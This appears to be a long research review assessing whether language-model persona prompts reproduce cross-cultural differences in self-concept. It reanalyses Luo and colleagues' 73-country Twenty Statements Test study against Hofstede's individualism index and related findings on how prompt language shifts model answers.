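The Chinese-speaking samples mostly fit the expected pattern, but the Japanese and Korean samples don't. Americans scored slightly higher than the Japanese on collectivism and about the same as Koreans. Oyserman and colleagues called these findings "truly startling" because so much research had used Japan and Korea as examples of collectivism without checking.

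Even the difference in individualism between Americans and Japanese people is small (d = 0.25). If scores follow a bell curve, a random American would score higher than a random Japanese person about 57 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the two groups did not differ.

Hofstede's original scores predict the collectivism results poorly. South Korea and Taiwan are one point apart on his index, yet one barely differs from the United States in collectivism and the other differs by a full standard deviation. Japan and India are two points apart, and their results also differ. The index predicts the broad pattern better, since Americans were generally more individualist and less collectivist than people in most other regions, with especially large gaps in collectivism for Africa. Oyserman and colleagues also reviewed research on self-concept and found that individualism and collectivism had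 moderate effects on it.

The results of these studies depended heavily on the choice of questions. Americans scored 0.49 higher than the Japanese on individualism scales that included questions about being unique, but 0.66 lower on scales that left those questions out. Both kinds of scale asked about personal independence, and researchers called both measures of individualism.

Most participants were students, and Oyserman and colleagues expected this to hide some of the difference between countries, since students tend to be better off and more exposed to Western ideas. The data only partly support this. The gap in individualism between Americans and Japanese was larger among adults (0.44) than among students (0.23), but only two of the studies had sampled adults. The gap in collectivism between Americans and mainland Chinese was larger among students (0.74) than among adults (0.52), though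 many of those adults were business managers, who are not typical either. Researchers therefore can't correct for a student sample by adding a fixed amount to the difference.

Results also depend on which Americans take part. In studies within the United States, African Americans scored higher on individualism than European Americans, by 0.31, and Latino Americans scored about the same as European Americans. Maricopa Community Colleges describe a study of the "About Me" section on Facebook in which African American users gave the most independent self-descriptions. A persona prompt that specifies only "an American" leaves open which of these groups the model will imitate.

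### Can people rate their own independence?

Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that a real difference between countries may not show up in the Japanese and Korean results, because people answer rating scales by comparing themselves with those around them. A Japanese student who goes along with her friends' plans nine times out of ten may call herself independent if everyone else she knows always goes along.

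Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009) therefore tried to avoid self-ratings by giving students in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan five tasks that measure independence indirectly. The Americans scored as the most independent and the Japanese as the most interdependent, with the British and Germans in between. But a student who looked independent on one task was no more likely to look independent on another. So independence may be a property of societies without being a consistent trait of the people in them. Researchers had the same difficulty when they looked for Hofstede's dimensions among individuals.

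Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, object that four countries are too few to establish a dimension of culture. They also complain that researchers blame the samples or the scales whenever a predicted difference fails to appear, so no result could count against the theory. Comparing oneself with one's neighbours probably does shrink differences between countries, but it should do so in Taiwan as well as in Korea, so it can't easily explain why the pooled data show a large gap for one and almost none for the other.

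The scales also have faults. The most popular one, published by Theodore Singelis in 1994, treats independence and interdependence as two separate traits. Levine and colleagues (2003) and another team tested whether people's answers fall into those two groups. They got values from 0.25 to 0.65 on an index of fit where 0.90 is usually the minimum for an acceptable result. The scale also has hardly any questions worded in the opposite direction, so someone who tends to agree with everything will score high on both traits.

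Markus and Kitayama had suggested that the interdependent self was also typical of Africa, South Asia and Latin America. In 1999, David Matsumoto pointed out that evidence for this was missing.

### Seven ways of being independent

To find out what independence consists of, Vignoles and colleagues gave 62 statements to 2,924 students in 16 nations and found seven groups of statements with correlated answers. They tested a revised questionnaire on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Both questionnaires included statements worded in opposite directions, and both analyses corrected for people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

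Each of the seven dimensions runs from independent to interdependent. Vignoles and colleagues also built a measure of national individualism from four sources, including Hofstede's index, and correlated it with each dimension across the cultural groups.

| Independent end | Interdependent end | An independent person... | Correlation with individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Receptiveness to influence | makes decisions without the family's advice | 0.75 |
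| Difference | Similarity | likes to stand out | 0.69 |
| Self-containment | Connection to others | can be happy while the family is sad | 0.56 |
| Self-expression | Harmony | speaks up even when it causes friction | 0.53 |
| Self-reliance | Dependence on others | avoids asking for help | −0.02 |
| Consistency | Variability | acts the same at home and in public | −0.15 |
| Self-interest | Commitment to others | puts achievements before relationships | −0.43 |

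National individualism predicts four of the seven dimensions well and two not at all. Its relationship with the seventh is the opposite of what was expected, as people in individualist societies were more committed to others. Hofstede's index alone would do somewhat worse than the table suggests. It is only one part of the combined measure and correlates with it at 0.74, so its correlations with the first four dimensions should be roughly 0.4 to 0.55.

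Across societies, the seven dimensions of independence don't all rise and fall together, so independence isn't a single thing at that level. Societies that valued difference nearly always valued self-expression too (a correlation of 0.88), but those where people kept their feelings separate from their family's were mostly those where people relied on others for help (a correlation of −0.89 between emotional separateness and self-reliance). Almost half of the correlations between dimensions were negative.

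Japan looks fairly individualist on the revised index, although Markus and Kitayama made it a leading example of the interdependent self. Measuring different aspects of the self separately helps explain this. Both Japanese samples were among the highest on self-direction and self-containment, but also on depending on others and on behaving differently in different company. A Japanese person may make her own decisions and keep her mood separate from her mother's, yet behave differently at work and at home. Averaging these three traits would describe her poorly, because she is independent on the first two and interdependent on the third. The other samples from southern and eastern Asia didn't share this profile, so Japan doesn't represent the region well.

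Other results also don't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else. Samples from sub-Saharan Africa scored highest of all regions on self-interest and self-containment, although they also valued similarity and depended on others. British samples lacked the emphasis on self-expression found elsewhere in the West. People in more developed nations were more self-reliant and self-directed but also more committed to others, so wealth wasn't linked to independence in every respect.

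The samples are broad but not representative. The non-Hispanic American sample is 92 people from Colorado Springs, and the sample from Hokkaido, in northern Japan, is people who attended public psychology lectures. So the overall pattern across 55 groups is more reliable than the position of any one country.

### Independent selves in Latin America

Latin America is the clearest exception to the link between collectivism and interdependence. Its countries are mostly collectivist on Hofstede's original list, and Guatemala has one of the lowest individualism scores of all. According to the textbook account, Guatemalans should therefore have interdependent selves, much like people in South Korea or Taiwan.

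Krys, Vignoles and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the "Cultural Binary"*, examined the four large international studies they could find. Together these covered 17,255 participants in 53 nations, according to Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons*. In all three studies that used versions of Singelis's scale, Latin Americans rated themselves as more independent than did East Asians or people in countries of north-western European heritage, including the United States. The pooled differences were more than 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations, respectively.

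These figures compare country averages, which vary far less than individuals do, so they are much larger than those of Oyserman and colleagues. They don't mean that nearly every Peruvian is more independent than nearly every Korean.

The fourth study, which measured seven dimensions, had similar results with adults and better questions. Latin American samples were more independent than East Asian samples, and at least as independent as Western ones, on five dimensions. Latin American participants saw themselves as different from others, said what they thought and acted consistently across settings. However, they were also the most open to influence when making decisions, so their independence differed from the Western kind. For example, a woman in Lima might ask her whole family whether to take a job, then openly disagree with their advice.

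Krys and colleagues report that peers and reviewers told them the finding "cannot be right". They suspect that other researchers had seen the same result and failed to publish it. By their count, Latin America accounts for 3 per cent of the research on this topic, compared with 42 per cent for countries of north-western European heritage and 39 per cent for East Asia. A language model that learned about culture and the self from this research would have been trained on very little text about the people whom the research describes least accurately.

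Krys and colleagues explain the result by history and ways of making a living. Rice farming ties people to one place and the same neighbours, while herding and settling a frontier reward those who can manage alone. Latin American societies are also more ethnically mixed, which may make it useful to state feelings openly, since strangers can't be expected to guess them. This explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after they had the result, and with only three regions to compare, many historical differences will fit the result.

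All of this evidence comes from ratings, so it doesn't establish what Latin Americans would write on the TST. A Guatemalan can rate herself as unique and outspoken and still begin her list with "I am a mother". A simulation could get the ratings right and the free descriptions wrong, or the reverse.

### What a faithful simulation should reproduce

The human studies give simulated people several targets that they could clearly miss.

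1. On the TST, personas of students at the University of Nairobi should give about as few social statements as American students, while Masai and Samburu personas should give around 80 per cent. A prompt that names only Kenya can't test this, because it doesn't say which Kenyans the model should imitate.

2. Japanese student personas should use fewer plain traits than American ones when the prompt says only "I am", and more when it adds "at home" or "with close friends". A model that has merely learned that Japanese people talk about groups would show the first effect without the second.

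3. Japanese personas should change their self-descriptions more than American ones do when the prompt puts them alone in a booth, with a professor or in a group.

4. On collectivism scales, American personas should score about the same as Japanese and Korean ones, and well below Taiwanese ones. A large gap for all three would suggest that the model is repeating the textbook contrast between East and West.

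5. Guatemalan and Peruvian personas should rate themselves as more distinctive and outspoken than Japanese or Korean personas, in spite of their countries' low IDV. They should also be more willing than American personas to let others influence their decisions.

6. Across many countries, Hofstede's index should correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.55 with self-direction, difference, self-containment and self-expression, and hardly at all with self-reliance or consistency. Self-interest should be lower in individualist countries. A correlation of 0.9 would look like a success in a paper on cultural sensitivity, but it would mean that the model had made countries follow the index far more closely than real people do.

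7. Personas from different countries should overlap. If a thousand simulated Americans and a thousand simulated Japanese fill in an individualism scale, an American picked at random should score higher than a Japanese person picked at random only about 57 times out of 100.

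## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe people from 73 countries

Most human studies with the Twenty Statements Test (TST) compared two countries. Luo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 take the test as people from 73 countries and regions, the most direct test so far of whether a model's self-descriptions follow Hofstede's individualism index (IDV). They predicted that personas from low-IDV countries would give more social self-statements, and in both models they did. A recalculation from their published table confirms the result but also shows that the difference is small and that IDV may not explain it.

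### How the simulated people took the test

The prompt asked for the ten statements "as if you are construing your own identity to yourself". It gave no age, sex, occupation or home town, so the country's name was the only fact the model had about the person.

Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 and collected 120 statements per country from GPT-3.5 in 12 runs (8,760 in total) and 50 per country from GPT-4 in 5 runs (3,650 in total).

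GPT-4 then coded every statement as social or not, including the ones it had written itself, using criteria drawn partly from Ma and Schoeneman's study of Kenyans and Americans. It coded each statement twice, adding a short justification such as "family connection" or "cultural heritage", and Luo and colleagues averaged the two rounds. Agreement between the rounds was 0.94 for GPT-3.5's statements and 0.83 for GPT-4's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The lower figure is a little disappointing, since GPT-4 was rereading the same text with almost no randomness. But noise of this size hardly affects the results, since correcting for it would only change a correlation of −0.37 to about −0.4.

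Six research assistants also coded GPT-4's statements, with three rating each statement. Some were much stricter than others, so Luo and colleagues converted their ratings into standardized scores. A country with a score of 1 is roughly one standard deviation more social than the average country. Standardizing removes the effect of a strict coder but also loses the actual share of social statements. The human ratings can therefore be used to rank Guatemala against Switzerland, but not to tell whether the Guatemalan persona gave five social statements or eight.

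### What Luo and colleagues concluded

| Statements written by | Coded by | Correlation with IDV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4 | People | −0.52 |

All three correlations are in the predicted direction and statistically significant (p = 0.002, p = 0.001 and p < 0.001, respectively).

Human studies had documented the pattern in only a few countries, but the models extended it to 73. Luo and colleagues therefore infer that GPT "has likely developed a deep and generalized representation" of how individualism relates to self-concept, and has not just copied published data. Because self-concept influences much else, they see hints that models could also simulate emotion, motivation and behaviour in a culturally sensitive way. They suggest that advanced models may be overcoming the biases in their training data, and write that the findings "confirm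 the feasibility of using AIs to replace or supplement human participants". They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they call the evidence initial and point out that self-concept is only one part of culture.

### How big the difference is

Hofstede's individualism index (IDV) accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation between countries in GPT-4's answers, as coded by GPT-4. This share is the square of the correlation between the index and the coded answers.

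A recalculation from the printed table gives a drop of about 1.2 percentage points in the share of social statements for every ten-point rise in IDV. The share for the United States (IDV 91) should therefore be a little over ten percentage points lower than for Guatemala (IDV 6), or about one statement fewer in a list of ten. Countries with an IDV above 50 average 36.5 per cent social statements and those below 50 average 41.0 per cent, a difference of less than half a statement per list. A reader given one list from each group would struggle to tell them apart by counting social statements.

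The correlation is also imprecise. With this many countries, a 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.37 runs from about −0.15 to −0.55. Even that is too narrow, because it treats Denmark, Norway and Sweden as independent evidence, when a model probably learned about all three from much the same text.

The table has 74 rows for 73 countries because Belgium appears twice, with an IDV of 75 in one row and 72 in the other. Dropping the second Belgium row weakens the correlations slightly, from −0.35 to −0.33 for GPT-3.5 and from −0.37 to −0.35 for GPT-4.

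Luo and colleagues cite Minkov and Kaasa's 2022 paper for their IDV scores, but the figures match Hofstede's original list, which Boyd reproduces for a management course in *Geert Hofstede™ Cultural Dimensions*. Using the revised scores would improve the prediction for some countries and worsen it for others. Japan's personas gave few social statements, which fits its revised ranking as fairly individualist. South Korea also ranks as more individualist than before, but its personas gave many social statements.

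### A column in the wrong order

The human ratings in the printed table seem to contradict the text. The American persona's rating is 0.69, well above average. The ratings' correlation with IDV is only −0.07, but Luo and colleagues report −0.52.

The cause is almost certainly a sorting error. The table's rows run from the highest IDV to the lowest, but the human ratings appear to be in alphabetical order by country, from Africa East to Vietnam. Matching them to the countries in that order gives correlations of −0.52 with IDV and 0.74 with GPT-4's coding, both as published. The 73 reordered ratings also average zero, as standardized scores should, and one value is left over for the extra Belgian row.

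So the reported correlation still holds, but that column needs to be reordered before anyone reuses the table. The next table shows the reordered column for a few countries.

| | IDV | GPT-3.5, coded by GPT-4 | GPT-4, coded by GPT-4 | GPT-4, coded by people (reordered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −1.03 |
| South Africa | 65 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.29 |
| Lithuania | 60 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
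| India | 48 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Japan | 46 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −1.22 |
| Guatemala | 6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.05 |

GPT-4's American persona made a larger share of social statements than its Japanese persona and about the same share as its Indian persona, according to GPT-4's own coding. Among human students, Americans made a smaller share of social statements than either Japanese or Indians. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, matched the direction of both human differences, and its American persona had the lowest share of any country.

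Results for single countries are shaky because GPT-4's share for each one comes from 50 statements, many of them nearly identical. The United States and Japan, for example, differ by about six statements. The overall ranking of countries also changed a good deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, its successor from the same company. The two models' columns correlate at only about 0.53.

The human coders' ratings fit the theory better than GPT-4's did. They put Americans and Japanese people close together and rated Indians as more social than either. People may be better at this kind of coding, or the many clues to nationality in the statements may have influenced them. A coder who reads about tamales and marimba music can guess that the persona is Central American, and if the coder also knows the theory, a borderline statement may start to look social. Luo and colleagues don't report removing such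 clues, which they could have done by replacing "tamales" with "traditional food" before the coders saw the statements.

### The West and everywhere else

Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand mostly have high IDV, but they are also richer than most of the world, and Luo and colleagues mention the concern that training data overrepresents educated, English-speaking and well-off people.

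In GPT-4's column, 33 per cent of statements by personas from these 22 countries were social on average, compared with 42 per cent for the other countries. This division accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation, more than twice as much as IDV does. Splitting each group again at an IDV of 50 shows why.

| | IDV above 50 | IDV below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 33% (20 countries) | 37% (Greece and Portugal) |
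| Everywhere else | 47% (9 countries) | 41% (42 countries) |

Personas from the nine high-IDV countries outside the West gave more social statements than any other group in the table, and Lithuania has the highest share of all 73 countries. If individualism explained the answers, these personas should have answered like Western ones. The nine countries also include South Africa, Israel and Hungary, which has a higher IDV than Denmark.

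After allowing for the difference between the two regions, the correlation between IDV and social statements is 0.03. In the human ratings it is −0.19, which is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance. The human ratings also show that the nine high-IDV countries outside the West are about as social as the 42 low-IDV countries, with averages of 0.30 and 0.36, while the 20 high-IDV Western countries average −0.87.

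The division between Western and non-Western countries also calls for caution. A division chosen after looking at the numbers is likely to fit them well, and "the West" combines wealth, religion, language and history in one label. Wealth may explain part of the pattern, because the human coders also gave very low ratings to Japan, Taiwan and Slovenia, which are rich countries outside the Western group. But they rated Russia, which is poorer, just as low. Luo and colleagues could have entered IDV, national income and region into one regression to see which of them still predicted the answers. Without that, the study supports a claim about Western and non-Western personas better than one about individualism.

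### Vegemite, tamales and yodelling

Region may matter so much partly because the models draw on national stereotypes. Luo and colleagues print six sample lists, and many of the statements in them are stereotypes of this kind. The Australian persona eats Vegemite sandwiches for breakfast and wears board shorts, and the Swiss one loves yodelling. The Singaporean one is fluent in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, the country's four official languages, although very few Singaporeans speak all four.

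Two of the lists have the heading "Guatemala", but the second is evidently Ecuador's. Its "I am" statements describe the country through a persona who enjoys ceviche, admires the Andes and the Amazon, and belongs to a society of "indigenous, mestizo, Afro-Ecuadorian, and white ethnic groups".

Twelve of the sixty statements describe the persona as a lover of something. None of the sixty mentions the persona's age, sex or a family role such as mother, son or wife, although the paper's first example of a social statement is "I am a mother."

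The prompt probably encourages this. A Swiss student taking the test in Zurich has no particular reason to think about being Swiss, since nearly everyone around her is too, but the prompt tells the model almost nothing except the nationality. That could affect the model's answers, much as two minutes of thinking about family and friends changed how students described themselves in Trafimow, Triandis and Goto's experiment.

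GPT-4 classified many national emblems as social, with justifications such as "cultural heritage" and "citizenship". The table below separates these from the other social statements in the six printed lists.

| Persona | Social statements out of ten | Justified by heritage, language or citizenship | Other social statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 3 | 0 | 3 |
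| Switzerland | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Singapore | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Guatemala | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Ecuador (printed as Guatemala) | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The Ecuadorian persona is the most social of the six, and far more social than the Australian, when statements about heritage, language and citizenship are counted as social. Without those statements, the Guatemalan persona is the most social, and the Australian moves ahead of the Ecuadorian because it talks about friends, barbecues and community. Luo and colleagues chose one list per persona as an illustration, so recounting these lists can't replace recoding all 73 countries. But 14 of the 27 social statements are social only if heritage or citizenship counts, so a recoding could change the main result substantially.

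GPT-4 also applied the heritage rule unevenly. It counted the Ecuadorian persona's love of ceviche as cultural heritage, but not the Guatemalan's love of tamales, the Singaporean's love of laksa or the Swiss persona's love of cheese and chocolate. If it was more likely to count food as heritage for some countries than for others, the coding could have created part of the difference between the countries.

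The coding is defensible because a nation is a group, so "I am a proud descendant of the Mayan civilization" names a group membership, which the TST is supposed to count. But Markus and Kitayama's theory is about people who define themselves through their relationships with others, and pride in one's national music is weak evidence of that. A Guatemalan who lives alone, ignores her relatives' advice and writes about loving the marimba would count as more interdependent on this measure than an Australian who spends every weekend with her family but writes only about the beach.

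### The missing human answers

Luo and colleagues compared the models with Hofstede's individualism index and with the general direction of earlier findings. They didn't compare them with people who had taken the same test in the same countries, and for most of the 73 countries they had no such data. The human studies they cite for this prediction cover the United States, Japan, Kenya, China and India, and Kenya is on their list only as part of "Africa East".

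A correlation with IDV can't replace that comparison. Suppose the model's shares of social statements correlate with IDV at a, and the human shares correlate with it at b. The correlation between the model and the humans can then be anything from

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a is −0.37 and b is, say, −0.5, the model's ranking of countries could correlate with the human ranking at anything from −0.62 to 0.99. Luo and colleagues would have reported the same result whether the model's ranking nearly matched the human one or largely reversed it.

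GPT-4's personas may misrepresent how Latin Americans differ from East Asians. On average, 44 per cent of the statements from personas for 13 Latin American countries were social, against 38 per cent for personas from Japan, China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. The gap is much wider in the human coders' ratings, with Latin America at 0.60 and East Asia at −0.37. Yet real Latin Americans rate themselves as more independent than East Asians do. This doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since people can rate themselves one way and describe themselves another. But if someone collected "I am" statements in Lima and Seoul, there is a real chance that the ones from Seoul would be more social.

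Running the Guatemalan prompt five times is closer to interviewing one imaginary Guatemalan five times than to interviewing five Guatemalans, so the repeated runs are not a sample of people. This doesn't invalidate the correlations, because Luo and colleagues counted each country once, however many runs it had. But each country's average describes a stock character, and the study doesn't show whether that character resembles an average citizen.

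*A Multi-Factor Evaluation of Fidelity in LLM-Based Cross-Cultural Surrogates* compares simulated Americans and Chinese people with a large human data set. The task was to judge which things go together, for example whether a monkey belongs with a panda because both are animals or with a banana because monkeys eat them. Americans and Chinese people reliably differ on such questions. The researchers simulated 100 people from each country in eight set-ups and repeated everything 30 times. Five set-ups reproduced the difference between the countries, but only one came close to its actual size. Without the human data, nobody could have told which one that was. Asking a model how answers are distributed in a population worked better than asking it to be one participant, which is what Luo and colleagues did.

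### A learned rule or knowledge of people

The best argument for Luo and colleagues' interpretation is that the models described people from countries the published studies don't cover. No famous paper reports how people in Suriname complete the sentence "I am...", so GPT-4 can't have copied the answer from one.

That rules out copying, but the model could still have combined each country's reputation with the textbook rule about collectivists. Luo and colleagues selected their 73 countries because each had a Hofstede score, and lists of those scores appear all over the web. Generalizing to Suriname is impressive if the model worked out something about Surinamese people, but much less so if it combined two facts taught in introductory international management courses.

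The recalculated figures also count against the simplest version of this alternative, that GPT-4 recalled each country's IDV score and applied the rule. Hungary's IDV is 80 and Greece's is 35, so Hungarians should have come out as less social than Greeks, but GPT-4 gave Hungary 0.41 and Greece 0.36. More generally, the answers should have followed IDV both inside and outside the West, and they didn't.

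A third explanation fits the numbers better, though it is a guess. English-language text may tend to describe Danes and Australians as individuals with hobbies and opinions, and Lithuanians and Surinamese as people with a heritage. A model trained on such text would write more social statements for non-Western personas without using Hofstede's scores or accurate information about how Lithuanians see themselves.

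Researchers could separate these explanations without much difficulty.

- They could give the TST to people in countries with no published results, after the model's training data ends, and check whether the model's ranking matches. This is the most convincing test and the most expensive, though six well-chosen countries might be enough.
- They could choose groups for which the textbook rule gives the wrong answer, such as university students in Nairobi.
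- They could tell the model not to mention its country, food, language or traditions. If the correlation with IDV disappeared, national emblems would have been producing it.
- They could invent a country, describe it as collectivist and ask for ten statements from one of its citizens. A model that gives the usual social answers for a place that doesn't exist is applying a rule, and its answers for Guatemala could come from the same rule.

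The last two tests need no human participants and would cost a few dollars.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 73-country test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 holds for newer models. A newer model's training data may include more about everyday life in Guatemala, but it probably also includes more about Hofstede.

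Hu and colleagues, who include Lin Qiu, a co-author of the 2024 paper, later concluded that language models "do not simulate human culture". They did not assign GPT-4o or ERNIE 4.5 a nationality, so their conclusion can be reconciled with the 2024 paper. A model may have no consistent culture when answering as itself but still give recognizably Guatemalan answers when asked to answer as a Guatemalan.

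Lu, Song and Zhang reported another finding about GPT and self-concept in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), that its answers shifted towards interdependence when it was prompted in Chinese. When *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison with more models and more questions, the language of the prompt made hardly any difference.

Recent studies that involve nationality measure other things. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examines the advice that GPT-5.4 and other recent models give to users from different countries. The personas in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) have traits based on Hofstede's scores, so they can't show how a model would respond to a country's name alone. The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, who found that naming a country changed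 GPT-5.4's answers a lot but brought them only slightly closer to those of real people.

Improving the prompt might increase accuracy more than improving the model. *SPeCtrum* tested which information about a person produces accurate "I am" statements, using 45 characters from American television series and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received a list of demographic facts, a summary of personality and values, a short account of the character's daily routine and preferences, or some combination of these. The account of routines and preferences worked best on its own, and adding the others made no clear difference. GPT-4o judged the accuracy while playing the character, which is a weak check. But 80 real people who judged agents built from their own answers also preferred the routines and preferences to either of the other two, and they liked the combination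 of all three best.

Luo and colleagues gave their models only a nationality, which is even less information than the demographic list. If the television results apply to national personas, telling the model how a Guatemalan woman spends her days should produce more statements about her and fewer about Guatemalan food.

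## What models say when no country is named

The effect of a persona prompt depends on the answers a model would give without one. If a model describes people in an American way when no country is named, its American personas will look accurate even if the word "American" has no effect, but its answers will have to change a lot for its Guatemalan personas to be accurate. Luo and colleagues tested only personas with a country, so their results don't show how much naming each country changed GPT's answers.

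Even a prompt that names no country is written in some language. If a model gives more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English, it has no single default persona. Researchers might then be able to vary the prompt's language instead of giving a country's name or its individualism score (IDV).

### GPT's average person

The most direct measurement of how a model describes an average person when no country is named uses a version of the Twenty Statements Test (TST). In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model, which they call only GPT, to "List 10 specific ways that an average person may choose to identify themselves." Each answer had to start with "I am...". They ran the prompt 1,100 times and compared the answers with data from human populations.

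GPT mostly described the average person by personal characteristics, such as "I am athletic" or "I am hard-working". Atari and colleagues had predicted this because they consider such answers typical of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They show the result in a chart, but their text gives neither the averages nor a significance test, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size. The coding is also debatable, because their examples of personal characteristics include "I am a football player", which a coder of the Twenty Statements Test (TST) could reasonably count as a social role.

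Most people don't live in WEIRD societies, so Atari and colleagues conclude that GPT has a biased picture of the average human. That is a fair reading, but the prompt differs from the human test. GPT was asked for ten ways someone might identify themselves, which invites a varied list, whereas a person taking the TST describes their own life. The prompt also didn't specify which population the average person came from. A student in Nairobi who got the same question in English would probably picture a Kenyan rather than a global average, and GPT may have defaulted to the sort of person English-language writers usually have in mind. Either way, a persona prompt that doesn't name a country tends to produce a Westerner.

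### Resemblance to Americans, and to Uruguayans

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT the questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables. For each nation, they correlated the average human answers with GPT's to measure how closely GPT resembled that nation.

GPT resembled nations less if they were culturally more distant from the United States. The correlation was −0.70 across the 49 nations with a distance score, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT matched a nation. GPT was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

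The data don't establish that GPT is individualist by default. The two nations closest to GPT were the United States and Uruguay, which have IDV scores of 91 and 36 on Hofstede's original list. GPT's resemblance to a nation was also more closely related to wealth than to cultural distance, with a correlation of 0.85 for both income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and the United Nations' Human Development Index. As in the 73-country study of personas, wealth could therefore explain the pattern instead of individualism.

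GPT's answers were closest to those of Americans but still differed from them. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main underlying components, GPT was an outlier on two of them compared with the human populations.

### Newer models

The GPT results are now dated, but later measurements also place models' default answers in or near the West. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative surveys. All five models gave answers similar to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart that positions countries by their answers to value surveys. When the prompt asked for the answers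 of a "typical person", the models fell among Catholic European countries. Their answers also varied much less than those of real people.

Luther and Brown gave Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and calculated how far each model's scores were from those of six countries. For prompts that named no country, the average distances are their totals divided by the number of models.

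| Country | Average distance from the models, all six Hofstede dimensions |
|---|---|
| United States | 128 |
| Iran | 141 |
| India | 159 |
| France | 164 |
| Japan | 209 |
| China | 210 |

The models were closest to the United States, as expected, but Iran came second and India was slightly closer than France. A simple contrast between Western models and non-Western countries can't explain that order. The newer models were also no better at matching people across countries. GPT-5's average distance from the six countries was 196, compared with 118 for GPT-4.

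These distances combine all six dimensions, so they don't show how individualist the models were. The questionnaire's individualism questions would be a weak guide to that, because people's answers to them hardly correlate with one another. The newer measurements all concern values, so they don't show whether a 2026 model still describes the average person as athletic and hard-working, which would be quick to test.

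### The same questions in Chinese and English

The main evidence that language acts as a cultural cue comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave both models the same psychological measures in English and Chinese, without naming a country. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the researchers ran each measure 100 times per language and reset the model between runs.

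Four of the study's seven tasks concerned social orientation, or how far someone puts the group before the self. In three of them, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*. In the fourth, they chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to family, friends, relatives or colleagues. This task came closest to measuring self-concept, because circles that overlap heavily represent a self that includes other people.

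The other three tasks concerned style of thinking. Psychologists expect Chinese people to pay more attention to context than Americans do, and Americans to rely more on formal logic.

| Task | Example | Difference when the prompt was in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scales | "I respect decisions made by my group" | More collectivist |
| Circles | A person and their family | More overlap |
| Explaining behaviour | Did someone act because of their personality or their situation? | More weight on the situation |
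| Logic | Plants are healthy and cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy | More likely to reject the argument |
| Expecting change | Will two kindergarteners who fight become lovers as adults? | Higher probability |

Both models shifted in the expected direction. The shift on collectivism also agrees with human data, since mainland Chinese people scored well above Americans in the studies Oyserman and colleagues pooled. The effect also appeared in a practical task, where GPT recommended family-themed advertising slogans more often in Chinese.

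Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". That description can mislead because those standards come from studies of people, where the standard deviation used to calculate d reflects how much individuals differ from one another. Among 100 runs of one model, it reflects only how much the model's answer changes from run to run. That variation is often very small, so a small shift can produce a large d.

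Hu and colleagues had models rate how often they would ideally feel calm and similar emotions. The average was 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese, on a scale with a maximum of 5. The difference is about a fifth of a point, but its effect size (d = 0.92) is larger than that of the gap in collectivism between Americans and mainland Chinese people. Comparing raw averages on the same questions is a better way to test whether a model shifts as much as people do.

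Lu and colleagues also added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China" to some English prompts. The models' answers became much like those they gave in Chinese, so researchers can get roughly the same shift without translating the prompts.

### Eight models and more questions

Kun Sun and Rong Wang tried to repeat these results in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. They used many more questions and eight newer models, four American (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). The table gives the average effect of language across all eight. A positive d means higher scores in Chinese.

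| Experiment | Items per language | Effect of language (d) | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a situation improve? | 60 | 0.05 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Why did someone behave this way? | 30 | 0.02 | Qwen, ERNIE, GPT |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 30 | 0.00 | None |
| How will a relationship develop? | 30 | 0.00 | Kimi, GPT |

The averages are almost zero. Sun and Wang conclude that the earlier result came from particular models and tasks, and that the language of the prompt doesn't reliably change a model's cultural orientation.

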